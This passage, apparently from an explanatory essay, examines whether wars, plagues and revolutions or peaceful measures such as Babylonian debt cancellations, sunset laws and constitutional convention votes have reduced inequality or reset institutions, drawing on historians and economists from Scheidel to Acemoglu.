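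Hoyer points out that inequality had also fallen in several Latin American countries in the 1950s and 1960s, although none of the four horsemen had recently struck them. Scheidel answers that these falls were brief and that inequality generally rose across 15 countries between 1938 and 1970. He also doubts that the more developed Latin American countries can be compared with the rest of the West, because their institutions and environment were so different. Hoyer thinks these differences make them a better test of a theory that is supposed to apply everywhere.

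Portugal is harder for Scheidel to dismiss because inequality there fell dramatically during the Second World War, although the country largely escaped the violence. Scheidel writes that the reasons "remain to be explained." The war may have affected Portugal through trade or prices, but that claim would need evidence.

Most of the Nordic countries are poor tests of whether leveling can be peaceful, though they are often cited as examples. Germany occupied Denmark and Norway during the Second World War, and Finland had a civil war in 1918 and later fought the Soviet Union. Sweden is a better test, and part of its leveling came after 1950. Hoyer complains that Scheidel considers schooling, growth, democracy and redistribution one at a time, as if each were a single event, when a combination kept up for decades might achieve more. Postwar Sweden had such a combination, and Waldenström describes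 much of how it worked in his account of homes and pensions.

### How good are Scheidel's replies?

Scheidel dismisses peaceful reductions in inequality because they were small, did not last, or depended on earlier violence. The first argument is his best, because nobody has found a peaceful reduction as fast and as large as those in France and Japan between 1914 and 1945. He argues that only violence could have destroyed so much capital.

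The argument about duration is weaker, because it applies to violent levelings as well. In Prato, wealth inequality rose above its earlier level about fifty years after the Black Death. In Russia, most of the Soviet leveling disappeared within a decade of the end of communism. Counting only levelings that last would therefore exclude some of Scheidel's own cases.

The argument about earlier violence is the hardest to assess. Scheidel's view that fear of communism helped reduce inequality in Sweden is plausible. But if that fear counts as a violent shock in Sweden, it should also count in Latin America, where elites feared communism too and inequality generally rose. Counting it would move Sweden from the peaceful levelings to the violent ones in the two-by-two table, and several Latin American countries to the shocks that failed to level. The thesis that only violence reduces inequality would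 then be easier to defend, but violence would look less effective at reducing it.

A fair test would require deciding in advance how long after a war, and how far from the fighting, an effect still counts. Sweden and Portugal would be counterexamples under a strict rule, such as one that counts only effects within twenty years and in countries that fought. If the rule were loose, hardly any part of the twentieth century would count as peaceful, and the thesis would be almost impossible to refute.

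### How did villages in Tokugawa Japan stay equal?

Japan had more than two centuries of almost unbroken peace under the Tokugawa shoguns (1603–1867), yet land in its villages remained fairly equally distributed. This is evidence against Scheidel's claim that inequality in stable societies rises or stays high.

The evidence comes from an unlikely source. The government had banned Christianity and required villages to register everyone's religion each year. Many registers also listed how much land each household held. Kumon (2019), in *The Deep Roots of Inequality*, collected registers and similar records from 591 villages and calculated a Gini coefficient for each. Some of his figures for other countries come from different kinds of records:

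| Place and period | What the figure measures | Gini | Households without land or wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1700–1868 | Land in villages | 0.53 | 13% |
| Sweden, 1750 | Rural wealth | 0.72 | 20% |
| Northwestern Italy, 1700–99 | Taxed rural wealth | 0.77 | Left out |
| Denmark, 1789 | Rural wealth | 0.87 | 59% |
| England, 1803 | All wealth | 0.93 | 87% |

Kumon finds no upward trend in Japan until the country began to industrialize. To measure changes within the same village, he uses 77 villages with records more than 25 years apart.

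The gap between Japan and Europe is probably smaller than the table suggests. The English figure covers the whole country, but the Japanese figure compares villagers only with their neighbors. It leaves out the lords, who took a large part of the harvest as tax, and the rich merchants of Edo and Osaka. The registers also valued land by its yield in surveys from around 1600, which nobody updated. These problems are less likely to explain the lack of a trend. Peasants could transfer land in an active market, so a few families could have bought out their neighbors over two centuries, but in most villages this apparently did not happen.

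Scheidel treats Japan as an exception. Kumon suspects it was part of a wider pattern, because governments in China and Japan had once distributed land among peasants in roughly equal shares. But both countries had abandoned the system by the tenth century, and the evidence for the centuries between then and Tokugawa rule is fragmentary. Scheidel could also point out that Tokugawa rule followed more than a century of civil war, but his account would then predict that inequality rose again during the long peace, and it did not in these villages.

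In Japan, inequality stayed fairly low without repeated shocks, at least among villagers. Because inequality did not fall, Japan is not a case of peaceful leveling.

This equality did not make them well off. Kumon has since studied 334 villages and argues that equal landholding helped keep Japanese wages low, according to the American Economic Association's *East–West preindustrial wage divergence* (2026). Families with more land had more children, mainly because they married earlier, but each additional piece of land had a smaller effect than the last. For example, a couple might raise an average of 1.5 children with no land, 2.5 with one field and 3 with two. Two couples would then raise 5 children between them if each owned one field, but only 4.5 if one couple owned both. Over generations, an equal village therefore becomes more crowded, and more workers compete for the same jobs. Kumon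 estimates that this explains 27 to 48 percent of the wage gap between Japan and England.

### How do the main cases compare?

| Case | Elite turnover | New property regime | Leveling | How long the leveling lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black Death, Tuscany | Little | No | Large | About 50 years in Prato, over 300 in Impruneta |
| Plague of 1629–30, northern Italy | Little | No | Almost none | – |
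| End of Roman rule, Britain | Yes | Yes | Probably very large | Centuries |
| Fall of the Tang, China | Yes | Unclear | Unknown | – |
| French Revolution | Partial | Yes | Small | Gone by 1910 |
| American Civil War, South | Brief | Yes | Moderate among white households | Unclear |
| Russian Revolution | Yes | Yes, until the 1990s | Large | About 70 years |
| World wars, France and Japan | Partial | Mainly in Japan | Large | Mostly still in place |
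| Chinese Revolution | Yes | Yes | Large | About 30 years for incomes |
| Land reform in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | In the countryside | Yes | Large for land | Landlords never returned |
| Tokugawa Japan, villages | Little | No | None, but inequality was already fairly low | – |
| Latin America, 2000s | Little | No | Small | Mostly still in place |

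## Do shocks lead to better institutions?

Shocks often weaken old institutions, but they don't reliably lead to better ones. The outcome depends largely on who is strong enough to take advantage, and they may prefer serfdom or dictatorship. There is only weak evidence that the reforms French armies imposed on parts of Germany caused growth, though economists have presented those reforms as a success.

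### What is a critical juncture?

*The Study of Critical Junctures* (Capoccia and Kelemen, 2007) defines a critical juncture as a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect a particular outcome. The period only has to be short compared with how long its effects last, so a decade can be a critical juncture for something that lasts a century, but not for something that happens a year later.

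Suppose that in a normal decade there is a 2 percent chance that a royal decision will determine whether peasants are free a century later. If a plague raises that chance to 40 percent for ten years before it falls back, those ten years are a critical juncture for serfdom. They may not be one for the monarchy or the Church, which could both keep their powers through the plague.

*What is a Critical Juncture?* (Soifer 2009) distinguishes two kinds of cause. Permissive conditions loosen the usual constraints, and productive conditions then determine what happens. Differences in productive conditions explain why countries that suffer the same shock end up with different institutions. For example, defeat in war may scatter a dictator's army, which is a permissive condition. Whether a parliament or another dictator takes over depends on productive conditions, such as which groups are armed and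 organized.

Capoccia and Kelemen argue that a period can be a critical juncture even if it brings no change, because people may consider a real alternative and reject it. Some scholars disagree. In 1932, armed supporters of Finland's far-right Lapua movement gathered at Mäntsälä and demanded a new government. The conservative president, whom many of them respected, told them over the radio to go home, and the revolt collapsed. Finland stayed a democracy, but it might not have. A historian who studied only the democracies that fell between the world wars would miss the decisions that saved others.

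### Why did serfdom decline in the west and tighten in the east?

After the Black Death, labor was scarce in both western and eastern Europe. Serfdom largely disappeared from the west, while in much of the east lords eventually tied peasants more firmly to the land.

Scarce labor can make serfdom either more or less attractive to lords. Suppose a free laborer costs 10 bushels of grain before a plague and 14 after it. A serf receives only 7, but his lord spends another 4 to keep him from running away, so he costs 11. Free labor is cheaper before the plague, and serfdom is cheaper afterwards. But if towns and other lords are so short of workers after the plague that they shelter runaways, keeping a serf from leaving might cost 8 instead of 4, which raises his total cost to 15 and makes free labor cheaper again.

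England's rulers tried to stop workers from benefiting. A royal ordinance of 1349 and the Statute of Labourers of 1351 ordered people to work for the usual pre-plague wages. Anyone under 60 without land or another living had to accept work if offered it, and workers who left before their contract ended could go to prison. Special justices enforced the rules and fined many people. But employers with unharvested fields had a strong reason to pay more than the law allowed, and wages eventually rose.

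In 1381 English rebels demanded an end to serfdom. Richard II promised it, then went back on his word once the revolt was over. Serfdom declined anyway, as tenants moved away and lords offered better terms to keep the others. By about 1500 few people in England were serfs, although Parliament had never abolished serfdom.

In *Why Nations Fail*, the economists Acemoglu and Robinson (2012) argue that the plague magnified small existing differences. They call institutions inclusive if they spread power and opportunity widely, and extractive if they let a few people take from the rest. According to the LitCharts study guide to the book, they think England was slightly more inclusive than eastern Europe before the plague, which is why power shifted toward ordinary people in England and away from them in eastern Europe.

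A small difference is easy to find once the outcome is known, so this argument needs evidence from before 1348. Some of that evidence points the other way. Many peasants east of the river Elbe were freer than peasants in England because lords there had attracted settlers in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries with low fixed rents and personal freedom.

The historian Robert Brenner argued in 1976 that the outcome depended on the relative power of lords and peasants. Peasants in western villages had long managed common land and resisted their lords together. Many eastern villages were newer, and lords or their agents had planned them, so peasants there were less able to act as a group. This explains how eastern peasants, who started out freer, could lose their freedom. Edwards (2021), in *Can Institutional Transplants Work?*, agrees that village communities were generally stronger west of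 the Elbe. But in much of the Rhineland, in western Germany, both villages and landlords were weak, so peasants could become free without strong villages.

The timing counts against the plague as the main cause. Edwards dates the start of the "second serfdom" in Silesia, now mostly in Poland, to the later sixteenth century, more than two hundred years after the Black Death. By then Europe's population had recovered, and eastern lords could sell grain to western cities. The plague may have contributed by reducing nobles' incomes and giving them a reason to seek more power over peasants, but many later decisions also mattered.

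Peters's explanation in *Government Finance and Imposition of Serfdom after the Black Death* fits the delay better. She argues that serfdom was against rulers' interests, but most nobles needed it to keep their position and could insist on it when a ruler depended on them to pay for an army. Using data from the fourteenth to the eighteenth centuries, she finds that serfdom came to places where rulers had few other ways to pay for war. On this account, a new war could allow nobles to insist on serfdom long after the plague.

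The difference had lasting effects. Silesia and the Rhineland both exported linen by the seventeenth century. Silesian landlords charged their serfs fees for looms and cloth, made them work for low wages and controlled who could buy what they produced. This kept the linen cheap, but when English machines made cotton cheaper still, the landlords persuaded the Prussian government to ban mechanized linen production. The industry withered in the nineteenth century. The Rhineland, where merchants had more freedom to start businesses, moved into cotton, silk and wool and later mechanized.

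### Did French occupation make Germany richer?

Between 1792 and 1815, France ruled parts of Germany directly or through satellite states. It abolished guilds, which controlled who could practice a trade, and many of the nobility's feudal privileges. It introduced a civil code that made people equal before the law. In *The Consequences of Radical Reform* (2011), Acemoglu, Cantoni and colleagues use these reforms as a natural experiment. They argue that France chose territories for military and ideological reasons, not because it expected them to grow, so later differences in growth might show the effect of the reforms.

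The economists compared 19 German territories. France had ruled two for 19 years, five for six years and one for three years, and it had not ruled the other eleven. Since there are no good income figures for the period, they measured prosperity by urbanization, the share of people living in towns of more than 5,000. Their main comparison leaves out the territories east of the Elbe, where serfdom had been stronger:

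| Year | Urbanization where France ruled | Urbanization elsewhere west of the Elbe | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1750 | 8.1% | 7.7% | 0.4 |
| 1800 | 11.8% | 8.5% | 3.3 |
| 1850 | 15.0% | 12.4% | 2.6 |
| 1875 | 28.7% | 22.2% | 6.5 |
| 1900 | 43.6% | 35.6% | 8.0 |

The gap more than doubled between 1800 and 1900, and almost all of the increase came after 1850. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that the reforms mattered most once industrial technology arrived and people could start new kinds of businesses. But more than a third of the 1900 gap already existed in 1800, before France ruled most of these territories.

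After controlling for fixed differences between territories and for changes that affected all of them, the economists estimate that each year of French rule was associated with 0.63 percentage points more urbanization by 1900, or 12 points for 19 years. That estimate is not statistically significant by itself, and they acknowledge that they find significant benefits only in some versions of the analysis. They are more confident that the reforms did no long-run harm.

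They also tested whether the reforms explained the growth. For each territory, they averaged the number of years that each of four reforms had been in force. In Brunswick, by 1850, the civil code had been in force for 6 years, the abolition of serfdom for 26, land reform for 25 and the abolition of guilds for 7, which gives an index of 16. Each additional year on the index was associated with about 0.3 percentage points more urbanization.

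Brunswick's figures are low because its old ruling family returned after Napoleon's defeat and reversed most of the reforms. The same happened in Hanover and Hesse-Kassel. In the Rhineland, which went mostly to Prussia, a new elite that had gained from the reforms successfully defended the French codes. The reforms lasted where a powerful local group wanted to keep them, as with the land reforms in East Asia.

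The most direct criticism concerns the dates in the index. Kopsidis and Bromley (2015), in *The French revolution and German industrialization*, changed 31 of 57 dates. They also dropped the abolition of serfdom as a separate reform, because they considered it part of land reform and thought serfdom had practically disappeared from many areas before the French came. The differences between the groups then become much smaller:

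| Territories | Average index in 1850, Acemoglu and colleagues | Average index in 1850, Kopsidis and Bromley |
|---|---|---|
| Ruled by France | 32.4 | 32.8 |
| Others west of the Elbe | 16.3 | 28.5 |
| Others east of the Elbe | 25.1 | 32.0 |

The disagreement is partly about what counts as reform. Acemoglu and colleagues date southern Bavaria's civil code to 1900, when a single code took effect across Germany. Kopsidis and Bromley use 1818, around the time new constitutions in the south German states limited noble privileges. 1900 is clearly too late for the start of legal equality in Bavaria, though a constitution that promises equality may change everyday law less than a full civil code does.

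Kopsidis and Bromley also point out that French rule was often brief and that Napoleon compromised with local nobles. In the satellite states, nobles could use the new code to redefine their feudal dues as ordinary private property. Kopsidis and Bromley think coal explains much of the later growth. As a check, Acemoglu and colleagues had left out the coal-rich Ruhr and got a similar estimate, though with weaker statistical support.

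Edwards's more basic objection is that there are too few territories to measure the effect. He calculates that, for judging uncertainty, the 13 territories west of the Elbe are equivalent to fewer than four equally informative ones. With a method better suited to small samples, the 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of 19 years of French rule runs from about 33 percentage points less urbanization in 1900 to about 41 points more. The data are therefore compatible with a large harm, a large benefit or no effect.

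The question remains open even with more detailed data. *The Impact of Institutions on Innovation* (Donges, Meier and Silva, 2023) finds that the German counties France occupied longest had more than twice as many patents per person as unoccupied ones. A VoxEU article about the research argues that these were not simply the most promising regions, since Prussia wanted to annex prosperous Saxony in 1815 and had to settle for the Rhineland and Westphalia.

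However, the Rhineland could have been less attractive than Saxony and still ahead of most of Prussia. Edwards notes that the territory Prussia held by 1815 had 16 industrial regions around 1800, nine of them in the Rhineland and five in Westphalia. He also studied wages, teachers' incomes and other measures across 447 Prussian counties. He found no benefit from French rule once he allowed for how far west a county was and for other regional differences.

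The French clearly brought legal reform forward in the Rhineland, but nobody has shown convincingly that this made the region richer. Comparing occupied territories with the rest of Germany could also understate the effect of the wars, because defeat may have led to reform in places France never ruled. Prussian officials had debated ending serfdom for decades, but Edwards writes that they began to act only after France defeated Prussia in 1806. Even then, former serfs in Prussia were not fully free of their landlords until about 1850. *Explaining German Economic Modernization* (Kopsidis and Bromley 2021) gives more credit to Prussia's own reformers and to gradual changes that had begun in the eighteenth century.

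### Did defeat help Germany and Japan by destroying interest groups?

In *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), the economist Mancur Olson argued that stable countries slowly accumulate organizations, such as cartels, trade unions and professional associations, that seek advantages for their members. These groups are hard to start because people who don't join often benefit from what the members win, but once established, they tend to last.

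A group can gain from a rule that makes its country poorer. Suppose its members receive 1 percent of national income, and a ban on competitors would bring them 10 million dollars a year but cost the country 100 million. Their share of the cost is only about 1 million, so they have a good reason to lobby for the ban. A country with hundreds of such groups will adopt new technology slowly.

Edwards gives an example from the Rhineland. The merchants of the Wupper valley had held privileges in the linen trade since 1527. When the businessman Jan Brügelmann tried to open a mechanized spinning mill there in 1782, they and the rural weavers' guild stopped him. Two years later he opened it in Ratingen, outside the valley. Olson's theory would predict the merchants' resistance to the new technology, but Brügelmann got around it by moving, without a war or revolution.

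Olson thought that dictatorship, defeat and occupation had eliminated many of these groups in Germany and Japan, while Britain's survived. This would help explain why West Germany and Japan grew much faster than Britain after 1945.

Recovery from the war could also explain the fast growth of West Germany and Japan. If war halves a country's output and it returns to its old level in ten years, it grows by about 7 percent a year even if its institutions don't improve. West Germany and Japan kept growing quickly after they had recovered, but that may be because they could copy American technology. France and Italy grew fast as well, although their interest groups had not all disappeared. Growth later slowed in both West Germany and Japan, as Olson's theory predicts will happen when interest groups form again, but it would also have slowed as they ran out of technology to copy.

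East Germany is a better test of whether removing interest groups is enough. It shared West Germany's defeat, and its Soviet occupiers destroyed the old business associations and independent unions even more thoroughly than the Western Allies did. Yet it became a dictatorship and fell far behind West Germany. In Soifer's terms, defeat was the permissive condition in both countries, and the occupying power was an important part of the productive condition. Olson may be right that interest groups slow growth, but destroying them also removes organizations that could resist a new dictatorship.

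### Does war eliminate bad governments?

The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that war determined which European states survived. Rulers needed money for armies, so they built systems to tax and borrow. Those who raised too little risked conquest by those who raised more. By Tilly's count, Europe had about 500 independent political units in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. Acemoglu and colleagues note that in Germany, Napoleon's reorganization alone reduced hundreds of states to fewer than 40.

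This process favored states that could win wars, which were not necessarily just or free, though the two sometimes went together. Britain's Parliament controlled taxes and backed the government's debts, so lenders trusted the government and it could borrow cheaply to fight. Rulers who needed taxes or recruits also had a reason to offer something in return, as Prussia's reformers did after 1806.

But a ruler could also pay for war by giving nobles more power over peasants. If Peters is right about serfdom, the same pressure that strengthened parliaments in some countries took away peasants' freedom in others. In the German towns Schaff studied, preparing for war often meant heavier taxes on the poor.

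War could eliminate the freer state, as it did in Poland. Polish nobles, a larger share of the population than in most of Europe, elected the king and sat in a parliament where a single member could block a law. The veto made it hard to pay for a large army. In 1791 Poland adopted a constitution that ended the veto and gave townspeople more rights. Russia invaded the next year, and by 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria, all absolute monarchies, had divided the whole country among themselves. Most Poles were serfs, so Poland was hardly a free society, but its conquerors won because of their larger armies rather than because they governed more justly.

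### When did shocks lead to worse governments?

The Great Depression hit most rich countries. In the United States it led to the New Deal, and in Sweden to a compromise between workers' and farmers' parties that expanded public works and supported farm prices. In Germany, mass unemployment helped the Nazis become the largest party in parliament in 1932. Conservative politicians who thought they could control Adolf Hitler persuaded the president to appoint him chancellor in January 1933. They might have chosen otherwise, so this was a critical juncture in Capoccia and Kelemen's sense, and it led to a dictatorship far worse than the troubled democracy it replaced.

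Cambodia had one of the most complete resets in history. Civil war and American bombing had weakened the government before the Khmer Rouge, a communist movement, took the capital in April 1975. They emptied the cities, abolished money and private property, and killed much of the old elite. In less than four years, between 1.5 and 2 million of the country's nearly 8 million people died from execution, hunger, disease and overwork. A Vietnamese invasion toppled the regime in January 1979.

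## Can societies reset themselves deliberately and peacefully?

Some rulers and lawmakers have tried to undo a build-up of debt or power before a war or revolution did. Babylonian kings canceled debts and freed debt slaves about once a decade, and their officials enforced the decrees. American states have made agencies expire unless legislators renew them, and have asked voters at fixed intervals whether to rewrite their constitutions. Powerful people have rarely lost much through these newer measures.

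### How did Babylonian kings cancel debts?

Around 1700 BCE, a Babylonian named Sherum-ili borrowed a few shekels of silver at 20 percent interest, when one shekel was a decent monthly wage. He let the lender use his field as security and expected to get back whatever the harvest was worth beyond the debt. The lender kept the whole crop. Sherum-ili's protector then wrote to the lender and demanded the barley, because King Samsu-iluna had just canceled such debts (Veenhof 2020, *Law and Trade in Ancient Mesopotamia and Anatolia*).

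Small debts could destroy a family. Grain loans carried about 30 percent interest, and after a bad harvest a farmer might lose first his land and then his freedom. Mesopotamian kings had been canceling debts since at least the 24th century BCE. According to Simonetti's *The Edicts of Debt Remission* (2022), kings in the Old Babylonian period usually did so when they took the throne, and sometimes again later. Samsu-iluna canceled debts four times in his 38-year reign.

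The fullest surviving text is the edict of King Ammisaduqa, from about 1646 BCE. The terms below come from J. J. Finkelstein's translation, which a forum user, peacefulpete, in *jubilee*, reproduced online:

| Obligation | Effect of the edict |
|---|---|
| Barley or silver lent at interest | Void |
| Beer or barley lent by a tavern keeper | Void |
| Overdue payments from herdsmen and other palace tenants | Canceled |
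| Money advanced for a trading journey or joint venture | Still owed, but without any added interest for lateness |
| Debt slavery of citizens of certain towns, or of their wives and children | Ended |
| Sale or pledge of a slave born in the household | Unchanged |

Lenders could exploit the exemption for trade by calling an ordinary loan something else. If witnesses testified that a supposed sale or deposit was really a loan at interest, the lender lost his claim. A lender who falsely said he had given the money for trade had to pay six times the amount or die. Anyone who had forced a debtor to pay since the last month of the previous reign had to return the payment, also on pain of death. This last rule presumably stopped lenders from rushing to collect when they expected a new king to cancel debts.

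The decree covered only existing loans, so people could start lending again immediately. Some contracts state that they were made "after the decree" to show that they were valid.

### Did creditors obey?

Lenders in Babylonia seem to have had little choice but to obey royal decrees cancelling debts. Veenhof points to letters and court records in which officials checked that people were following the decrees. But some contracts from outside Babylonia include clauses that require the borrower to pay even if the king "washes away" debts. The Assyriologist F. R. Kraus thought that these clauses had no legal force and were meant to intimidate borrowers. Veenhof replies that lenders would hardly have included them if they never worked.

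Returning land was harder than cancelling a loan. *Redemption in the Old Babylonian Period* (Moore, 2020) identifies a tablet from the reign of Rim-Sin I of Larsa, in southern Mesopotamia, as the first known edict from the period that ordered buyers to return property. The edict covers houses, orchards and riverside fields. A buyer who had built a house on a ruined plot could hand over another ruined plot instead.

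Private contracts from Larsa suggest that buyers usually kept the land. Rede (2006), in *Decreto do rei*, follows the property buyer Iddin-Amurrum, who paid 66 shekels for a house. Five years later, after a royal decree, he paid the sellers' family another 16 shekels to keep it. He paid 5 more for a plot that had cost 17 shekels. Rede finds few cases in which sellers got the original property back. In practice, the decree gave sellers a chance to bargain for more money, and buyers like Iddin-Amurrum remained large landowners.

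The decrees therefore did more for people who had lost their freedom than for people who had sold their land. They also did not change the law of debt. A farmer whose debts the king had canceled could borrow at 20 or 30 percent the next spring and be in trouble again within a few years.

### Were the kings protecting themselves from rich creditors?

The economist Michael Hudson thinks societies can reset themselves deliberately and peacefully. Kings had a practical reason to cancel debts, since a farmer who had to work for his creditor could not also serve in the army, dig canals for the king and pay taxes. In *“Moral Hazard” vs Mutual Aid* (2018), Hudson argues that rulers also saw creditors with large estates as a rival power, and that large fortunes seem to have disappeared from Larsa and Babylonia in the 18th and 17th centuries BCE. If he is right, kings canceled debts to weaken a competing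 elite, much as Albertus's modern rulers did by breaking up estates.

Some specialists have doubted that the decrees achieved much. Samuel Kramer called an early Sumerian reform "too little, too late," and Stephen Lieberman argued that kings would not have kept repeating the measure if it had solved the problem. Hudson replies in *Modern (Mis)interpretations of Clean Slates* that the kings never expected to abolish debt, only to reverse its worst effects. That is a fair answer, since a measure can be effective and still need repeating.

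The kings' motives are harder to establish. The legal historian Raymond Westbrook emphasized their religious duty to keep society in balance. Rede replies that the irregular timing of the decrees fits economic trouble better, though he doesn't rule out religion. Hudson's clearest ancient source for the military motive is Diodorus, a Greek writer of the first century BCE, who was explaining the reforms of an eighth-century BCE pharaoh. Hudson infers that Mesopotamian kings had thought the same way a thousand years before the pharaoh.

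The terms of the decrees support only part of his argument. According to an LSE review of his book, he holds that most of the canceled debts were owed to rulers. Forgiving those debts cost the palace money and did nothing to weaken its rivals, and the exemption for trade protected the richest merchants. Veenhof adds that the palace could never have collected many of these debts anyway. The kings clearly had an interest in keeping farmers as taxpayers and soldiers. They may also have set out to break a rival class, but that is much less certain.

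### What happens if lenders know the date?

Babylonian lenders could not know exactly when the next decree would come, which helped keep credit available. Suppose a lender charges 20 percent a year and there is a 10 percent chance each year that the king cancels the debt. If he lends 100 shekels, he gets back 120 nine times out of ten and nothing the other time, or 108 on average, so lending is still profitable. But if he knows the king will cancel all debts next spring, he won't make any loan that falls due after that.

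The biblical law of Deuteronomy 15 canceled debts every seventh year, which gave lenders a reason to refuse loans as that year approached. Its writer warned Israelites not to turn away the poor when the year was near. Later, Rabbi Hillel introduced a legal device called the *prosbul*. Before making a loan, the lender declared in front of judges that he would collect it whatever happened. He could then hand the claim to the court, which was exempt because the law covered only private lenders. The *prosbul* let poor people borrow again, but only because their debts would no longer be canceled.

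The Jubilee of Leviticus 25 was a more ambitious plan. Every fiftieth year, land would go back to the families that had sold it, and Israelites who had sold themselves into service would go free. Foreign slaves would not, and a house sold in a walled town became the buyer's for good after a year. Since buyers knew when the next Jubilee would come, the rules based the price of land on the number of harvests left before it. A sale was in effect a lease, and the buyer lost nothing when the land went back. If a field earned 2 shekels a year, a buyer would pay 80 shekels for it 40 years before the Jubilee but only 10 shekels five years before.

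There is no clear record that anyone carried out a Jubilee. Veenhof finds no sign that Israelites followed the rules of Deuteronomy 15 either. During the Babylonian siege of Jerusalem, slaveholders freed their Hebrew slaves and then took them back. About 150 years later, according to the book of Nehemiah, poor families were again pledging their fields and children. Nehemiah, whom the Persian king had appointed governor, made the creditors swear to return the land.

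As Hudson notes, the biblical laws took control of debt relief away from kings. A king could no longer delay it, but nobody was responsible for carrying it out. The one release of land in this story happened because a governor insisted on it.

### What did Solon change in Athens?

In 594 BCE, Athens was close to civil war. Many poor Athenians were in debt to the rich, and some had become slaves. Both sides accepted Solon, an aristocrat and poet, as a mediator with special powers. He canceled debts, brought back some of the Athenians whom creditors had sold abroad, and banned loans secured by the borrower's own body. He also made wealth instead of noble birth the qualification for high office. But he refused to carry out the redistribution of land that many of the poor had hoped for.

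The details of Solon's debt cancellation are uncertain because, apart from his own poems, the main accounts date from more than 250 years later. The Athenian historian Androtion believed that Solon had only lowered interest rates. In another account, some of Solon's friends heard about the plan in advance, borrowed heavily to buy land, and then owed nothing. True or not, the story illustrates how an expected cancellation can benefit well-connected borrowers as well as scare off lenders.

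Solon did not end the conflict between Athenian factions, and about 35 years later Peisistratus made himself tyrant. But his ban on enslaving Athenian debtors lasted. Unlike the Babylonian decrees, it applied to future loans, so nobody had to issue it again.

### Do sunset laws remove what has outlived its purpose?

Under a sunset law, a government agency or another law ends on a fixed date unless legislators vote to keep it. An agency's supporters must therefore pass a bill to save it, whereas normally its opponents would have to pass one to abolish it.

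In theory, a sunset law makes an agency much easier to close. Suppose two legislative chambers and a governor each have a 30 percent chance of wanting to close an agency, independently of one another. Abolishing it in the normal way requires all three to agree, which happens 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7 percent of the time. Under a sunset law, the agency closes if at least one of them refuses to renew it, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 66 percent.

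Sunset laws, which close government agencies on a set date unless legislators renew them, have led American states to close few agencies of any importance. Colorado passed the first general sunset law for state agencies in 1976, and 35 other states followed within about five years. The reviews took a lot of time and money. According to the political scientist Richard Kearney, about a dozen states had repealed or suspended their laws by 1990.

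Texas has one of the strongest systems for reviewing whether to keep government agencies. Since 1977, most of its agencies have come up for renewal about every 12 years. A commission of ten legislators and two members of the public, with its own staff, investigates each agency, holds hearings and recommends whether to keep it. Texas has abolished about 40 agencies this way and merged about 50 more into others. Many were small, such as the Pink Bollworm Commission, which dealt with a cotton pest. Most agencies survive, often with changes to how they work. The reviews may well be worth the effort, but they are closer to regular inspections than to a reset.

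Legislators renew most agencies because few people want them to lapse. Someone who dislikes the way a state licenses doctors may still not want it to stop licensing them. Doctors also care more about the decision than most voters do and are much better organized, as Olson's theory of interest groups predicts.

Politicians can also use the threat of expiry as a bargaining tool in an unrelated dispute. In 2017, a bill to extend several Texas agencies, including the Texas Medical Board, missed a deadline in the state House. Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick, who ran the Senate, held back the Senate's version to force a special session on property taxes and on which bathrooms transgender people could use. He got the session, and legislators renewed the agencies after two months of uncertainty, but the bathroom bill failed.

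### Should every generation write its own constitution?

Thomas Jefferson thought that all laws, including constitutions, should expire. In September 1789 he wrote to James Madison from Paris that the earth belongs to the living and that one generation has no right to bind the next. He then tried to calculate how long a generation's authority lasts.

Jefferson used French mortality tables to imagine a society in which 23,994 people were born every year and died at the usual ages. It would always have 348,417 people over the age of 21, and half of those alive at any moment would be dead within 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19 years. After that, he argued, the people who had agreed to a law would no longer be a majority, so enforcing it any longer would be "an act of force and not of right."

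The answer depends on how long people live. If everyone died at 81 and the number of births never changed, adults would be spread evenly between the ages of 21 and 81, and half of them would die within 30 years.

Jefferson expected the objection that the living can always repeal a law they dislike. He answered that the power to repeal a law is not equivalent to having it expire, because people cannot easily assemble, their representatives may be corrupt, and factions may control the legislature. This is his best argument, because a right to change the rules may be of little use under an entrenched order.

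Madison replied in February 1790, warning that a government which kept expiring would lose the respect that comes with age, and that there might be a dangerous gap before people agreed on a new one. Property would lose value as the laws protecting it neared their end, and people would fight over whether to restore the old rules. He thought it fair for later generations to help pay debts that benefit them, such as those for a war of defense. He also argued that people accept existing laws by not repealing them. Without such tacit consent, he saw no basis even for majority rule, since nobody is born having agreed to it.

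Madison's practical objections are convincing against a system in which every law expires, but much weaker against a regular vote on whether to revise the constitution, because the existing constitution stays in force if people vote no.

### What happens when states ask their voters?

Fourteen American state constitutions require a regular vote on whether to hold a constitutional convention. Five states hold the vote about every 10 years, Michigan every 16, and eight every 20. If a majority says yes, voters elect delegates to the convention and later decide whether to accept its proposals.

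In Michigan's latest vote, on November 3, 2026, voters rejected a constitutional convention that would have met in 2027. *Constitutional convention fails, Money Out of Politics approved* (Arney, 2026) described the result as "a loud 'no'". It was expected, since a pre-election poll, *Michigan voters oppose constitutional convention by nearly 2 to 1* (CBS News), found 51 percent of likely voters against the proposal and 26 percent for it. Voters had also repeatedly turned down earlier chances to rewrite the 63-year-old constitution, according to *Michigan elections* (House, 2026).

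WKAR's *Michigan voters reject constitutional convention, approve campaign finance restrictions* (2026) reports that the same voters overwhelmingly approved new limits on political contributions from utilities, government contractors and others. So Michigan's voters were willing to restrict powerful interests, but not to open the whole constitution to change.

Other states have voted the same way for decades. The last convention that one of these votes produced met in Rhode Island in 1986. In New York's 2017 vote, more than 80 percent of voters said no, after trade unions warned that a convention might cut public pensions. Groups that disagree about nearly everything else often campaign together against a convention because each fears losing some clause of the existing constitution.

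A regular vote can still serve its purpose when the result is "no", because it gives the living the choice Jefferson wanted them to have. A "no" is also better evidence of consent than the silence that Madison took as consent. But it can't show whether voters are content with the constitution or simply don't trust the politicians who might rewrite it.

### How long do constitutions last?

In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton estimated that a typical national constitution written since 1789 lasts about 19 years, the same as Jefferson's figure. Fewer than one in five reaches 50 years. Constitutions in Western Europe have lasted about 32 years on average, compared with about 12 in Latin America.

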